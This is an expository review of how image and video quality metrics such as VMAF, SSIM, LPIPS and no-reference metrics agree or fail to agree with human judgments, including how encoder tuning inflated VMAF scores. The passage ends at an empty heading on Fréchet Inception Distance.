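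Pinson warns against using either method to decide which of two metrics is more accurate. The number of viewers changes in steps, so a tiny change in the error rate can move a metric from two viewers to three. The confidence interval depends on how a metric spreads its scores, and in the multimedia data its changes were unrelated to accuracy. Both methods are also for single clips and would need further work before anyone could use them on averages for whole systems, which speech tests usually measure.

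Pinson's account of how metrics fail implies another weakness in the comparison with viewers. Three viewers who compare two encoders on a hundred clips will probably pick the better one, because their errors are mostly random. But a metric rated as equal to three viewers may pick the worse encoder on every clip if that encoder produces a kind of damage the metric doesn't detect.

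## Netflix's VMAF: what happened when encoders were tuned to the metric

Nobody had designed the video systems in VQEG's tests to score well on the metrics, but once a metric becomes popular, encoder developers have good reason to do so. Developers did this with Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion (VMAF), a full-reference metric from Netflix. The streaming consultant Jan Ozer recounts in Streaming Learning Center's *VMAF is Hackable* that VMAF launched in June 2016 and replaced PSNR in the system that chooses encoding settings for each Netflix title.

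Netflix wanted the metric to help it choose how to encode video. *VMAF* (Li, 2019), a talk by the Netflix engineer Zhi Li, gives the example of an episode limited to 1,000 kilobits per second, which might look better in high definition with some blockiness or in standard definition without it. Li also wanted to know which of two codecs makes a clip look better. The metric had to measure the damage from compressing a picture and from shrinking it and enlarging it again.

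### How VMAF works

VMAF combines three kinds of measurement. Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the information in the original picture a viewer could still get from the processed one. VMAF calculates it at four scales, from fine to coarse. The detail loss metric (DLM) estimates how much visible detail has survived. The third is motion, the difference between neighbouring frames.

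Netflix trained a support vector machine, a standard machine-learning method, to predict viewers' mean opinion scores from these features. The default model predicts how a video would look on a high-definition television in a living room, according to the *Models* page of the software's documentation. The software scores each frame, and users normally average those scores.

VMAF scores run from 0 to 100. *Performance of AV1 Real-Time Mode* (2020) maps them to the five-point opinion scale in steps of 20, from 20 for "bad" to 100 for "excellent". According to Ozer, a viewer would notice a six-point difference half the time.

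### Agreement with viewers

The most detailed independent check comes from Moscow State University, which runs annual comparisons of video codecs. *Objective video quality metrics application to video codecs comparisons* (Antsiferova, Yakovenko et al., 2021) used 28 source clips and 789 encodes of them, made at three bitrates with encoders for H.264, H.265, AV1 and other standards. People recruited online saw two encodes of a clip and chose the better one. The researchers collected 320,294 choices and gave each encode a quality score based on how often it won.

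VMAF correlated best with these scores. MS-SSIM, an older metric that compares the structure of two pictures at several scales, was some way behind, and PSNR was last among the full-reference metrics. But the researchers calculated the correlations separately for each clip, and even PSNR did well, because comparing versions of the same clip is easier than comparing a football match with a cartoon. *Barriers towards no-reference metrics application to compressed video quality analysis* (2019) reports average correlations of 0.99 for VMAF's phone model and 0.98 for PSNR on the 2018 part of the data, which had 473 viewers. VMAF had a much clearer advantage on AV1 video, where PSNR's correlation dropped sharply.

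A later benchmark from the same university, *Video compression dataset and benchmark of learning-based video-quality metrics* (2022), covered 2,486 compressed videos, and VMAF was again the best full-reference metric. These results are a good reason to use VMAF to choose between encodes, and many companies do. *Rate-Perception Optimized Preprocessing for Video Coding* (2023) lists Netflix, Meta, TikTok, Intel and the Alliance for Open Media, the industry group behind AV1, as users. Developers often start with PSNR because it is fast enough to test thousands of configurations, and use VMAF later.

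### Why more contrast gives a higher score

VMAF's weakness follows from how VIF handles contrast. In a small area of the picture, let S be the variance of the original pixels, which is large where there is a lot of detail. N is noise in the viewer's visual system, and V is noise that the processing has added. The gain, g, is the slope of the line that best predicts the processed pixels from the original ones:

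g = covariance of original and processed pixels / variance of original pixels

VIF is then the information that reaches the viewer from the processed picture, divided by the information that would have come from the original. Both are sums over all areas of the frame:

VIF = Σ log₂(1 + g²S / (V + N)) / Σ log₂(1 + S / N)

An unchanged picture has a gain of 1 (g = 1) and no added noise (V = 0), so its VIF is exactly 1. Compression smooths away detail, which lowers the gain below 1, and it usually adds noise. Multiplying every pixel value by 1.5, however, raises the gain to 1.5 and adds no noise.

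Suppose one area has S = 30 and N = 2. The original carries log₂(1 + 15) = 4 bits. After compression with g = 0.8 and V = 4, log₂(4.2) = 2.07 bits remain, and VIF is 0.52. After a contrast boost with g = 1.5 and V = 0, there are log₂(34.75) = 5.12 bits and VIF is 1.28, so by this calculation the boosted picture contains more of the original's information than the original does.

DLM can also exceed 1, and its designers intended this. It splits the picture into details of different sizes and directions and compares the strength of each with the original. If the original strength is 10 and the processed strength is 15, DLM normally counts only 10 as preserved. But if vertical and horizontal detail have grown in almost the same proportion, which is typical of contrast enhancement, it counts all 15.

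In *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, Li (2020) applied sharpening and histogram equalisation to the first frame of Akiyo, a well-known test clip. Sharpening exaggerates edges, while histogram equalisation spreads out the brightness values to increase contrast. Netflix responded with a variant called VMAF NEG ("no enhancement gain"), which limits g to 1 in VIF and stops DLM from counting more detail than the original had. The table gives both scores without the software's usual cap at 100.

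| Version of the frame | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Histogram equalisation | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary AV1 encode | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| AV1 encode tuned for VMAF | 104.8 | 87.7 |

The sharpened frame's score rose because of DLM, which had risen to 1.07. Its weight in the regression was enough to lift the total even though all four VIF values were below 1. After histogram equalisation, both features exceeded 1. Limiting the gain in VIF alone would therefore have left part of the problem unsolved.

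The last two rows are from libaom, an AV1 encoder to which Google had added a mode that tunes video for VMAF. The tuned encode scored higher on VMAF than both the ordinary encode and the uncompressed original. NEG reversed the order of the two encodes. No viewers rated these frames, so the reversal shows how strongly the score depends on the treatment of contrast, but not which encode looks better. NEG also penalises enhancement rather than just ignoring it. It took 12 points off the sharpened frame and 19 off the equalised one, in effect scoring both as clearly damaged.

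### Tuning the picture and asking viewers

Researchers in Moscow had noticed while comparing codecs that changes in contrast affected VMAF. In the 2019 paper *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion*, Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues adjusted sharpening and histogram equalisation on four clips before compressing them. On a frame of water and grass, light sharpening raised VMAF from 68.2 to 72.0, although the two versions looked practically the same. SSIM, the single-scale predecessor of MS-SSIM, hardly changed. Ozer then raised the VMAF scores of two files with a simple script, but could not keep SSIM steady. Neither experiment included a panel of viewers, and disagreement between two metrics does not show which is wrong.

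A larger experiment, reported in *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues, 2021), did include viewers. It applied common picture adjustments to 618 high-definition videos. For adjustments with several settings, a genetic algorithm searched for those that gave the highest VMAF by repeatedly keeping the best combinations and varying them. The most effective method, a form of histogram equalisation that works on one region of the picture at a time, raised VMAF by a median of 50.2% and a maximum of 218.8%.

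The researchers measured gains against the score of an original video compared with itself, which is normally about 100, so gains of this size are possible only without the cap. The cap would hide gains on video that already scores about 100 but leave room for them on compressed video, which scores lower. The gains persisted when the researchers compressed some of the adjusted videos at 2 to 10 megabits per second.

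For the viewer comparison, Siniukov and colleagues chose six videos that differed in brightness, detail and motion. Each came in six versions, the original and five adjusted ones. The 114 participants were recruited online and looked at pairs of images, picking the better one in each. The researchers included some pairs with an obvious answer and discarded the votes of anyone who got these wrong, which left 1,584 votes.

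The adjustments had raised VMAF by an average of 46%, but viewers preferred the original to an adjusted version 58.3% of the time. The researchers took this to mean that the versions were mostly indistinguishable, but a nearly even split can also occur when people see a difference and disagree about which version is better. If the votes were spread evenly over the possible pairs, about 530 involved an original. With that many votes, 58.3% would be hard to explain by chance, so the original probably had a small advantage.

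That average also combines very different results. Viewers ranked one adjustment, a tone-mapping method that compresses the range of brightness, above the original, and ranked a combination of sharpening and brightness correction last. Yet the two raised VMAF by nearly the same amount, 37.0% and 34.6%. Six videos are a small sample, but this contrast is the study's most damaging result for VMAF.

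NEG resisted tuning better than ordinary VMAF, but not completely. The combination that viewers had ranked last raised NEG by 5.9% on average and by up to 23.6%, with a rise of more than 5% in 15 of 22 videos. This is probably because NEG limits the gain only above 1, and compression has already pulled it below 1, which leaves room to raise it. In the invented example, raising the gain of the compressed area from 0.8 to 1 with the same added noise would increase VIF from 0.52 to 0.65, all of which would count toward NEG. Some of that increase may be a real improvement, since it restores contrast the original had. Siniukov and colleagues thought that videos tuned for NEG looked better than those tuned for VMAF, but their panel had judged adjustments meant to raise ordinary VMAF.

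Tuning for VMAF also saved more bits by altering the picture than by improving the compression. Siniukov and colleagues cite results from the developers of libaom's tuning mode, who reached the same VMAF with 37.9% fewer bits by preprocessing the video, but with only 4.7% fewer by changing how the encoder allocates bits. Someone who saw only the combined saving might have mistaken it for a major advance in compression.

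### The case for rewarding enhancement

A reader of Ozer's article objected that this isn't necessarily a fault. The reader argued that VMAF is supposed to predict what people see, and people often like more contrast, so if their ratings rise with the score, VMAF is right and SSIM is wrong. Ozer partly agreed, having found that some enhanced clips looked better, but in others the added contrast darkened the video and made it noticeably worse while VMAF still rose. Li similarly thinks that enhancement can please viewers when done well, but that VMAF overestimates quality when it is overdone.

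The objection is strong if the aim is to predict how much subscribers will like what they see. Viewers did rank tone mapping first, and a metric that counted every departure from the original as damage would not reflect this. The objection is much weaker if the aim is to choose an encoder. Suppose viewers prefer encoder A's pictures to encoder B's, but only A includes a contrast filter. The same filter could be put in front of B, so the preference is not evidence that A compresses better. Ozer suggests testing such a product by compressing a clip so heavily that the damage is obvious. If the damage disappears, the product has improved compression. If the damage remains and only the contrast has changed, the higher VMAF score is suspect.

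A panel of viewers can settle the matter only if they are asked the right question. The Moscow participants chose the image they preferred, which measures appeal. Asking how far each version departed from the original would have measured fidelity, and tone mapping might then have done badly. Siniukov and colleagues recommend checking similarity to the original as well as viewers' preferences.

NEG can be the worse choice when nobody is inflating the score. Li found that it correlated with viewers' ratings as well as ordinary VMAF did on two datasets, one from Netflix and one from VQEG, although its scores were typically one to three points lower. Antsiferova and colleagues found a lower correlation for NEG than for ordinary VMAF, perhaps because their tests included many commercial encoders that may have been enhancing the picture, while Li's datasets contained only compression and scaling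 damage. They advise using ordinary VMAF to compare versions of one algorithm, or encoders known not to inflate it. In Streaming Learning Center's *Netflix Addresses VMAF Hackability with New Model*, Ozer similarly suggests using the ordinary model to choose day-to-day encoding settings and NEG to compare codecs or preprocessing products.

### Why correlation was not enough

Medical researchers had met the same problem long before with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that clinical trials use when the outcome patients care about would take too long or too many patients to observe. For example, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of death, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the irregular heartbeats until the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found in the late 1980s that some of these drugs increased deaths.

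The statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989 what a surrogate has to satisfy. A test of whether the treatment changes the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it changes the real outcome. The central requirement is that, once the value of the surrogate is known, knowing which treatment a patient received adds no information about the outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

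For VMAF, the surrogate is the score, the outcome is the viewers' rating and the treatment is whatever a developer did to the encoder. For the score to be a valid surrogate, clips with a VMAF of 85 must look equally good on average whether or not someone sharpened them. The Moscow viewers' judgments of tone mapping and of sharpening with brightness correction suggest that they do not.

An ordinary validation study can easily miss this. Suppose that viewers' ratings depend only on how much detail a clip retains, on a scale from 0 to 100, and that a metric measures this perfectly but adds 10 points if the clip has been sharpened. The correlation between metric and ratings is then 1.0 within both the sharpened and the unsharpened clips. If half the clips are sharpened and retained detail has a standard deviation of 20 points in both halves, the correlation over all clips is still 20 / √(20²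 + 5²) = 0.97. Yet a developer can add 10 points to every clip's score by sharpening it, and viewers will see no improvement.

The correlation stays high because most of the variation in such a dataset comes from compression, which lowers the score and the ratings together. A developer tuning an encoder needs to know whether the change that raised the score also raised the ratings, and the correlation doesn't measure that. To find out, someone has to show people the same clips with and without the change, as Siniukov and colleagues did. The same argument applies to speech systems trained on a speech metric and to language models trained on an LLM judge's scores.

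A metric can be a good substitute for human judgment on one kind of change and a bad one on another. VMAF's agreement with viewers on compressed clips supports using it to choose a bitrate or a resolution, because those options differ in the kind of damage VMAF was trained on. That agreement doesn't support using VMAF to judge a filter that a search algorithm selected for raising VMAF.

### VMAF in 2026

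The test rules for AV2, the successor to AV1, reduce the problem by switching off pre-filtering, so nobody can raise a score by sharpening the video before it reaches the encoder. Lei, Vibhoothi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Video Quality Evaluation Methodology and Result of AV2 Compression Performance* that developers must also report several metrics besides VMAF. In the test configuration for video on demand, AV2 needed 33.8% fewer bits than AV1 for the same VMAF, and 29.8% fewer for the same PSNR. Across six metrics, the saving ranged from 27.3% to 34.4%.

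All six show a large saving, which is fairly strong evidence of better compression. It is less certain how much of the saving viewers would notice, because these results include no human ratings and the developers had tracked VMAF through 13 releases between 2021 and 2025. Switching off pre-filters also doesn't affect processing within the codec itself. Li had pointed out that a standard could build enhancement into the decoder, where a rule against pre-filters would not apply.

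In June 2026, Netflix announced a new generation of VMAF models, called v1, on the metric's software page. According to the video software company Fora Soft, v1 limits the enhancement gain by default, so users no longer have to choose a special variant for this. Fora Soft also reports that Netflix added models for high-dynamic-range video on October 26. The Moscow experiments used the older generation, so they cannot show how well v1 resists tuning.

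Developers have continued to tune for the metric. By June 2026, another AV1 encoder, SVT-AV1, had gained a VMAF mode that sharpens the video without calculating VMAF, according to the news site streamingmeme. The mode sharpens noisy frames less and limits how much each pixel can change, which may spare viewers the worst oversharpening.

Some researchers now use VMAF scores in place of human ratings as the ground truth. *JEVQA* (2026) predicts video quality from several kinds of data about a file, and one of its experiments uses VMAF v1 scores for 1,936 encodes this way. This is much cheaper than convening a panel of viewers, but a predictor that reproduces those scores perfectly will also reproduce VMAF's errors, and comparing its predictions with the scores will not reveal them.

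## Image quality metrics on material they were not validated on

Developers inflated VMAF scores by tuning encoders to the metric. A metric can also fail when nobody is trying to raise its score, if people apply it to kinds of images its developers did not check. No-reference metrics failed this way when people applied them to ordinary photographs and video instead of laboratory test sets. Many full-reference metrics failed when image-processing systems began to invent detail as well as lose it.

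### Scoring a picture without the original

A reliable no-reference metric would be very useful. A platform could use it to assess videos uploaded by users, for which it has no undamaged originals to compare against, and a camera could use it to warn the photographer of a bad picture in time to take another. LLM judges that grade chat answers without a reference answer also have nothing to compare against.

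Pinson (2023), in *Why No Reference Metrics for Image and Video Quality Lack Accuracy*, reviewed 26 independent evaluations of no-reference metrics and ran 32 of the metrics on six sets of rated images and six of rated videos. The developers had claimed Pearson correlations between 0.66 and 0.99, but Pinson measured correlations between 0.0 and 0.63 and concluded that none of the metrics was accurate enough for industry to use.

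Pinson's earlier study, *Analysis of No-Reference Metrics for Image and Video Quality of Consumer Applications* (2020), gives figures for individual metrics. The metrics all date from 2011 to 2016, and their developers had not trained them on the test data. The table omits the sign of each correlation because some metrics give higher scores to worse pictures.

| Metric | Developers' figure | Photographs and clips as the camera recorded them | Streaming clips | HD television clips |
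|---|---|---|---|---|
| OG-IQA | 0.90–0.95 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| NIQE | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| QAC | 0.84–0.88 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| BRISQUE | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| VIIDEO | 0.65 | – | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| SSEQ | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.20 | – |
| IL-NIQE | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.10 | – |

Pinson says this was not a fair test of the metrics' intended use. Their developers had mostly worked with JPEG compression, artificial noise and blur in professional pictures, while the new material included amateur photographs from dozens of cameras. Pinson also had to pool ratings from five experiments without aligning their scales, which probably made the metrics look somewhat worse in the camera column. The streaming clips may have made the metrics look better, because lower bitrates there came with lower resolution, so a metric that only detects blur would do well.

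Even with generous allowances, the developers' figures are hard to believe. Ratings from two panels of five viewers typically correlate at 0.85 or more, so a claim of 0.94 implies that the metric could replace a small subjective test. Pinson suggests that such claims need extraordinary proof and may be a sign of overtraining.

### What went wrong with no-reference metrics

The traditional test sets contain a small number of good source pictures, each damaged in many ways. A developer who trains a metric on such a set has many examples of compression but very few of different subjects, cameras and lighting. Pinson's test sets therefore seldom repeat a scene. The streaming set, for example, has 813 different four-second scenes.

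*Critical analysis on the reproducibility of visual quality assessment using deep features* (Götz-Hahn, Hosu and Saupe, 2020) found that information from the test data had leaked into the training in several papers that had reported accuracy far above the best in the field.

The human ratings create another difficulty, which more data does not remove. Most developers of no-reference metrics want to predict damage from compression, but people who rate a clip by itself also respond to a shaky camera, poor light or a dull composition. For this reason, *Video Quality Research on No Reference Metrics*, an overview from the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, the US government laboratory where Pinson works, calls aesthetics and camera capture confounding factors. A full-reference metric largely avoids them because the original has the same composition and camera shake, and viewers can rate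 how far the processed version departs from it.

Suppose compression accounts for 30% of the variance in a set of ratings, and camera work and subject, both unrelated to compression, account for the rest. A metric that measured compression damage perfectly would correlate with the ratings at only √0.3 ≈ 0.55. It could still be useful to an engineer monitoring an encoder, who needs to measure only compression damage. It would be a poor fit for a consumer product because, as Pinson points out, ordinary users can't tell a codec's faults from a camera's and won't trust a score that ignores much of what they see.

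The effect of the same damage also depends on the subject of the picture. *A Missing Factor in NR Metrics* (Pinson, 2025) describes clips of a football crowd, filmed at the same event at different zooms. Blocks of the same size made small figures hard to make out but left most of the larger faces distinct. Pinson noticed the effect while developing an edge-based metric, when a plot of its draft scores against viewers' ratings showed very different responses to these clips. Pinson suggests that the size and number of objects in a picture influence how people perceive damage, but this is still a hypothesis.

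### SSIM and LPIPS

Having the original solves the problem of camera work, but a full-reference metric still needs a rule for what counts as a difference. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2004, compares small patches of the two pictures. For a patch x of the original and the matching patch y of the processed picture, μ is the average brightness, σ² the variance and σxy the covariance:

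SSIM = [(2μxμy + C₁)(2σxy + C₂)] / [(μx² + μy² + C₁)(σx² + σy² + C₂)]

The constants C₁ = 6.5 and C₂ = 58.5, for brightness values up to 255, keep the result stable in dark or flat patches. The picture's score is the average over all patches, and identical pictures score 1. Covariance is large only when light and dark pixels are in the same places, so SSIM measures whether the structure is preserved.

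Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares two pictures using a neural network that other researchers had trained to recognise objects. It runs both pictures through the network and records the activations at several layers, which respond to features ranging from simple edges to complex patterns. It then subtracts one set of activations from the other at each position, squares the differences, weights them and adds them up, so a lower LPIPS means a closer match. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to people's judgments of which of two damaged image patches looked more like the original.

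SSIM and PSNR can give very low scores to a convincing picture. In an invented example, three systems try to restore a patch of grass with a brightness variance of 400, and all of them get the average brightness right.

| Restored patch | Variance | Covariance with original | Mean squared error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same grass at half the contrast | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0.82 |
| Flat green | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0.13 |
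| New grass, equally detailed, with the blades in other places | 400 | 0 | 800 | 0.07 |

Most people would probably find the new grass more lifelike than the flat patch, but the new grass has twice the squared error and half the SSIM. LPIPS penalizes the new grass less than those metrics do, because many of its network's activations depend more on the kind of texture than on the position of each blade.

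### Why the smallest error can look unnatural

Super-resolution, the task of making a large, detailed picture from a small one, regularly produces this conflict because the small picture doesn't contain enough information to determine the large one. Suppose a pixel on a zebra had a brightness of either 100 or 200, with equal probability. Guessing 150 gives a squared error of 50² = 2,500 every time, and no other guess has a lower average. But if every uncertain pixel is set to 150, the stripes blur into grey. A system that picks 100 or 200 at random has a squared error of 0 half the time and 100² = 10,000 the other half, an average of 5,000. If it also keeps neighbouring pixels consistent, the zebra has proper stripes, though some may be in the wrong place.

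Blau and Michaeli (2018) proved a general version of this in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*. They call the average error against the original distortion, D. By perceptual quality they mean how closely the statistics of a system's outputs match those of natural images, a difference that determines how well an ideal observer could tell the two apart. For each D they ask how natural the outputs of the best possible system could be:

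P(D) = the smallest possible difference between outputs and natural images, among all systems whose average error is at most D

Allowing more error can only add systems to choose from, so P(D) never rises as D grows. P(D) is also convex for common measures of difference. No system can be below the curve, and a system on its sloping part can reduce its error only by making its pictures less natural. A system above the curve can still improve both error and naturalness, so the theorem doesn't justify a blurry picture that also has a large error.

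A system can produce perfectly natural images without more than doubling the lowest possible squared error. If it draws its answer at random from all the originals consistent with the input, in proportion to their probability, its error is exactly twice the minimum, as in the zebra example, which is a loss of 3 dB in PSNR. The trade-off between naturalness and error applies to every measure of error against the original, including LPIPS, although Blau and Michaeli found it weaker for distances between network features.

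Almost any full-reference metric will rank crude systems well, because the better ones produce pictures that have lower error and also look more natural. But when systems are close to the perception-distortion curve, the one with the lowest error may look worst.

### Super-resolution before and after generative models

In the late 2010s, developers began to build systems of this kind with generative adversarial networks (GANs). They train one network to make pictures and another to tell them from real ones, which pushes the first to add realistic texture. Gu and colleagues (2020) built a test set called PIPAL to find out whether existing metrics could evaluate the results. They included pictures from GANs, which earlier test sets had not, and collected more than 1.13 million human judgments. They found that metrics which had worked on older kinds of damage agreed much less with human judgments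 of GAN output.

Diffusion models, which build a picture step by step out of noise, have since made the problem worse. In *Bridging the Perception Gap in Image Super-Resolution Evaluation*, Su, Rocafort and colleagues (2025) used each of seven super-resolution models, three of them diffusion models, to enlarge the pictures in five standard test sets by a factor of four. At least 15 people compared each pair of versions of the same picture and chose the one with better perceptual quality. The study covered 2,496 images, including the originals.

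The table gives the average Spearman correlation between each metric and the observers' ranking of versions of the same picture. The column for older methods comes from a 2017 set of 1,620 images made by nine methods, none of them a diffusion model. DISTS is similar to LPIPS but treats texture and structure separately, and DeQA-Score is a no-reference metric built on a large language model that can process images. RQI is Su and colleagues' own metric.

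| Metric | Needs the original | Older methods | Modern, DIV2K | Modern, RealSR | Modern, DRealSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | yes | 0.95 | −0.35 | −0.22 | −0.35 |
| PSNR | yes | 0.95 | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.36 |
| DISTS | yes | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| LPIPS | yes | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| NIQE | no | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| DeQA-Score | no | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| RQI | yes | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

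The older set also varied the degree of enlargement, which makes ranking easier and explains some of the drop. But a narrower range of quality can only pull a correlation toward zero, not make it negative. SSIM picked the observers' favourite model for only 2% to 6% of the pictures, while choosing at random among the seven models would have been right about 14% of the time.

Su and colleagues attribute the negative results for SSIM and PSNR to the perception-distortion trade-off. LPIPS and DISTS had a different problem on RealSR, where many of the originals are rather poor photographs. Both metrics measure closeness to the original, so they penalise a model's output for looking better than it. No-reference metrics avoid this problem but can't detect when a model has turned a letter into a different shape. The best models also differ only slightly from each other, while most metrics come from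 studies of obvious damage.

### How far the problem goes with diffusion models

A larger study suggests that metrics agree less with human ratings when the images come from diffusion models. *DISRQAD* (Kukuzei, Borisov and colleagues, 2026) collected 205,578 ratings of 14,000 enlarged images, 10,000 from ten diffusion methods and 4,000 from four non-diffusion methods. Raters scored each image separately on a five-point scale. Across 51 metric configurations, the median Spearman correlation with the mean opinion score was 0.65 for the non-diffusion images and 0.27 for the diffusion images.

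The no-reference metric Q-ReAlign-pro did best of the 51 metrics on diffusion images, but reached only 0.43. Q-Align, which also uses a model trained on both pictures and text, fell from 0.81 to 0.42, and PSNR fell from 0.63 to 0.26. FGResQ, built specifically for restored images, fell from 0.59 to 0.01. The perceptual index PI, which researchers had used to rank entries in a 2018 super-resolution contest, was at −0.10.

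Some of this could again be due to a narrower range of quality, but probably not all. If range alone explained Q-Align's fall from 0.81 to 0.42, the same narrowing would have reduced FGResQ's correlation only to about 0.23. The results also depend heavily on the model that made the images. Q-Align reached 0.71 on images from PassionSR and 0.18 on images from DiT4SR, though both are diffusion methods. A single average for "diffusion models" would therefore poorly predict how the metric will do on another one.

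The 0.81 on ordinary super-resolution is still notable for a no-reference metric, given how badly earlier ones did in Pinson's tests. Kukuzei and colleagues chose only detailed, clean source photographs, so bad camera work can't have influenced the ratings much. They also used Q-Align itself to select the photographs, which complicates the comparison with other metrics.

Full-reference metrics did better in a study of video. *How Accurate are Video Quality Models for Diffusion-Based Video Super-Resolution?* (Herb, Göring and colleagues, 2026) compared six upscaling methods on a 4K screen, with both compressed and uncompressed input. LPIPS, DISTS and another metric based on neural networks correlated significantly better with viewers' judgments than conventional or no-reference metrics did. The methods ranged from Lanczos, a simple interpolation formula, to recent diffusion models, so there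 were probably more large differences to detect than in Su and colleagues' comparison. Even so, Herb and colleagues concluded that no metric was accurate enough to replace a viewer test.

### What retraining can repair

Su and colleagues recovered some of the lost agreement with human judgment with their metric, RQI. Conventional training treats the original picture as perfect and teaches a metric how much worse each damaged version is. To train RQI, they took any two versions of a picture, used one as the reference, and had the network predict the difference between the two versions' human scores. The difference can be positive, so RQI can recognise an output that is better than its reference.

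The training data mattered too. When Su and colleagues trained the same network conventionally on a set of artificially damaged pictures, its correlation with observers on RealSR was 0.24. Training on PIPAL, which contains GAN output, raised this to 0.47, and the new method raised it to 0.50. On DRealSR, where the poor quality of the originals was a bigger problem, the new method produced nearly all the improvement, raising the correlation from 0.37 to 0.53. Correlations of 0.50 and 0.53 are still modest, and they come from a study that Su and colleagues designed to show what was wrong with existing metrics.

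Retraining can also make a metric worse on images it already handled well. Kukuzei and colleagues adapted ten metrics to a set of super-resolution images that included diffusion output. This raised the full-reference metric TOPIQ from 0.40 to 0.44 on diffusion images but lowered it from 0.81 to 0.69 on the others. A small model they trained in two stages, first on general image damage and then on super-resolution, did best on diffusion images at 0.50 and scored 0.73 on the rest.

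Sharpening a picture can also raise its score on learned metrics, as it does with VMAF. In *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that three popular no-reference metrics gave steadily higher scores to newer generations of restoration systems, in line with how the pictures look. But sharpening alone also raised the scores, so a higher score may reflect either better detail or just more detail.

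### Accuracy or appearance

The human studies of super-resolution, like the Moscow test of VMAF, measured how appealing the pictures looked, not how closely they matched the original. Kukuzei and colleagues' raters never saw the original, so they could have given a very high score to a crisp, attractive picture that showed the wrong number on a door.

Appeal is probably the right criterion for holiday photographs, but it is dangerous for a medical scan or a photograph of a suspect's number plate, where a blur may be more useful than invented detail. Yu and colleagues accept that fidelity comes first in medical imaging and remote sensing, but argue that people should judge pictures meant for people to enjoy. They still see a role for metrics in training, rapid iteration and large comparisons.

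SSIM measures agreement with the original image. The studies show that this agreement has become a bad predictor of which modern system people like best, but a negative correlation with preference doesn't prove that SSIM is useless. The studies also don't show that SSIM is a good measure of the kind of fidelity a radiologist needs. That would require a different test, such as whether radiologists reach the same diagnosis from the restored scan as from the original.

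### JPEG AI and compression that is hard to see

Fidelity is also the aim of high-quality compression, where metrics have done much better. JPEG AI, from the committee behind the ordinary JPEG, is an image format that uses neural networks to compress and rebuild images. Its faults look different from the familiar blocks and halos.

Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression*, compressed five photographs with JPEG AI at ten bitrates each. They asked 459 people recruited online which of two compressed versions differed more from the original. In most comparisons, they made the damage easier to see by enlarging the picture, doubling the pixel errors and flickering between the compressed version and the original. They used the answers to score each compressed version in just noticeable differences (JND),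 where one unit is a difference a typical viewer detects half the time.

Comparisons without these aids were much harder to do reliably. Quality checks flagged 51 of their 98 batches of answers, compared with 46 of 600 for the enhanced comparisons.

The researchers combined their results with existing ratings of the same photographs in five conventional formats, for a total of 300 images. A follow-up, *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues, 2025), tested 27 metrics on these images and separated barely visible damage, up to one JND, from more obvious damage. The table gives Mohammadi and colleagues' Spearman correlations, except in the last column, which gives Jenadeleh and colleagues' figures for JPEG AI alone.

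| Metric | All images | Up to 1 JND | Above 1 JND | JPEG AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVVDP | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| IW-SSIM | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| HDR-VDP-3 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| VMAF NEG | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| SSIM | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| VMAF | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| LPIPS | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.61 | – |
| PSNR | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| DISTS | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.69 | – |
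| TOPIQ | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.66 | – |

CVVDP, the best metric overall, models the eye's sensitivity to contrast and colour on a particular display. IW-SSIM is a version of SSIM that gives some areas of the picture more weight. Both performed well across the whole range. SSIM, which ranked modern super-resolution systems worse than chance, also did well here. TOPIQ, the best full-reference metric on ordinary super-resolution in Kukuzei and colleagues' study, completely failed to rank images with barely visible damage. Mohammadi and colleagues think learned metrics did worse because their training data seldom included images of such high quality.

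Jenadeleh and colleagues found that most metrics, including CVVDP, gave JPEG AI images better scores than images from older formats with the same visible damage. These correlations do not reveal that bias, because a metric can rank JPEG AI images correctly among themselves, which is enough to choose a bitrate, and still wrongly favour JPEG AI over another format.

VMAF NEG did best on JPEG AI, but that result comes from 50 images made from five photographs. In Streaming Learning Center's *When Metrics Mislead*, Jan Ozer suspects it was a coincidence, since Netflix had not trained the metric on neural compression. Ozer also reports that VMAF erred the other way on the neural video codec Deep Render, showing a bitrate advantage of only 3% over the conventional encoder SVT-AV1 when viewer tests showed 45%. No constant correction for neural codecs would fix both errors.

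Retraining seems more promising. Ozer describes a study in which Majeedi and colleagues measured how well metrics ranked conventional and neural video codecs by average quality. On a rank correlation that allows for uncertainty in the ratings and had a ceiling of 0.975, PSNR reached 0.82, VMAF retrained on video from such codecs reached 0.90, and the researchers' own metric reached 0.93.

CVVDP was the best metric on high-quality images in Mohammadi and colleagues' results. Even after they fitted a curve to put its scores on the JND scale, those scores differed from the human scores by more than the panel's margin of error on 59% of the images.

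### Fréchet Inception Distance

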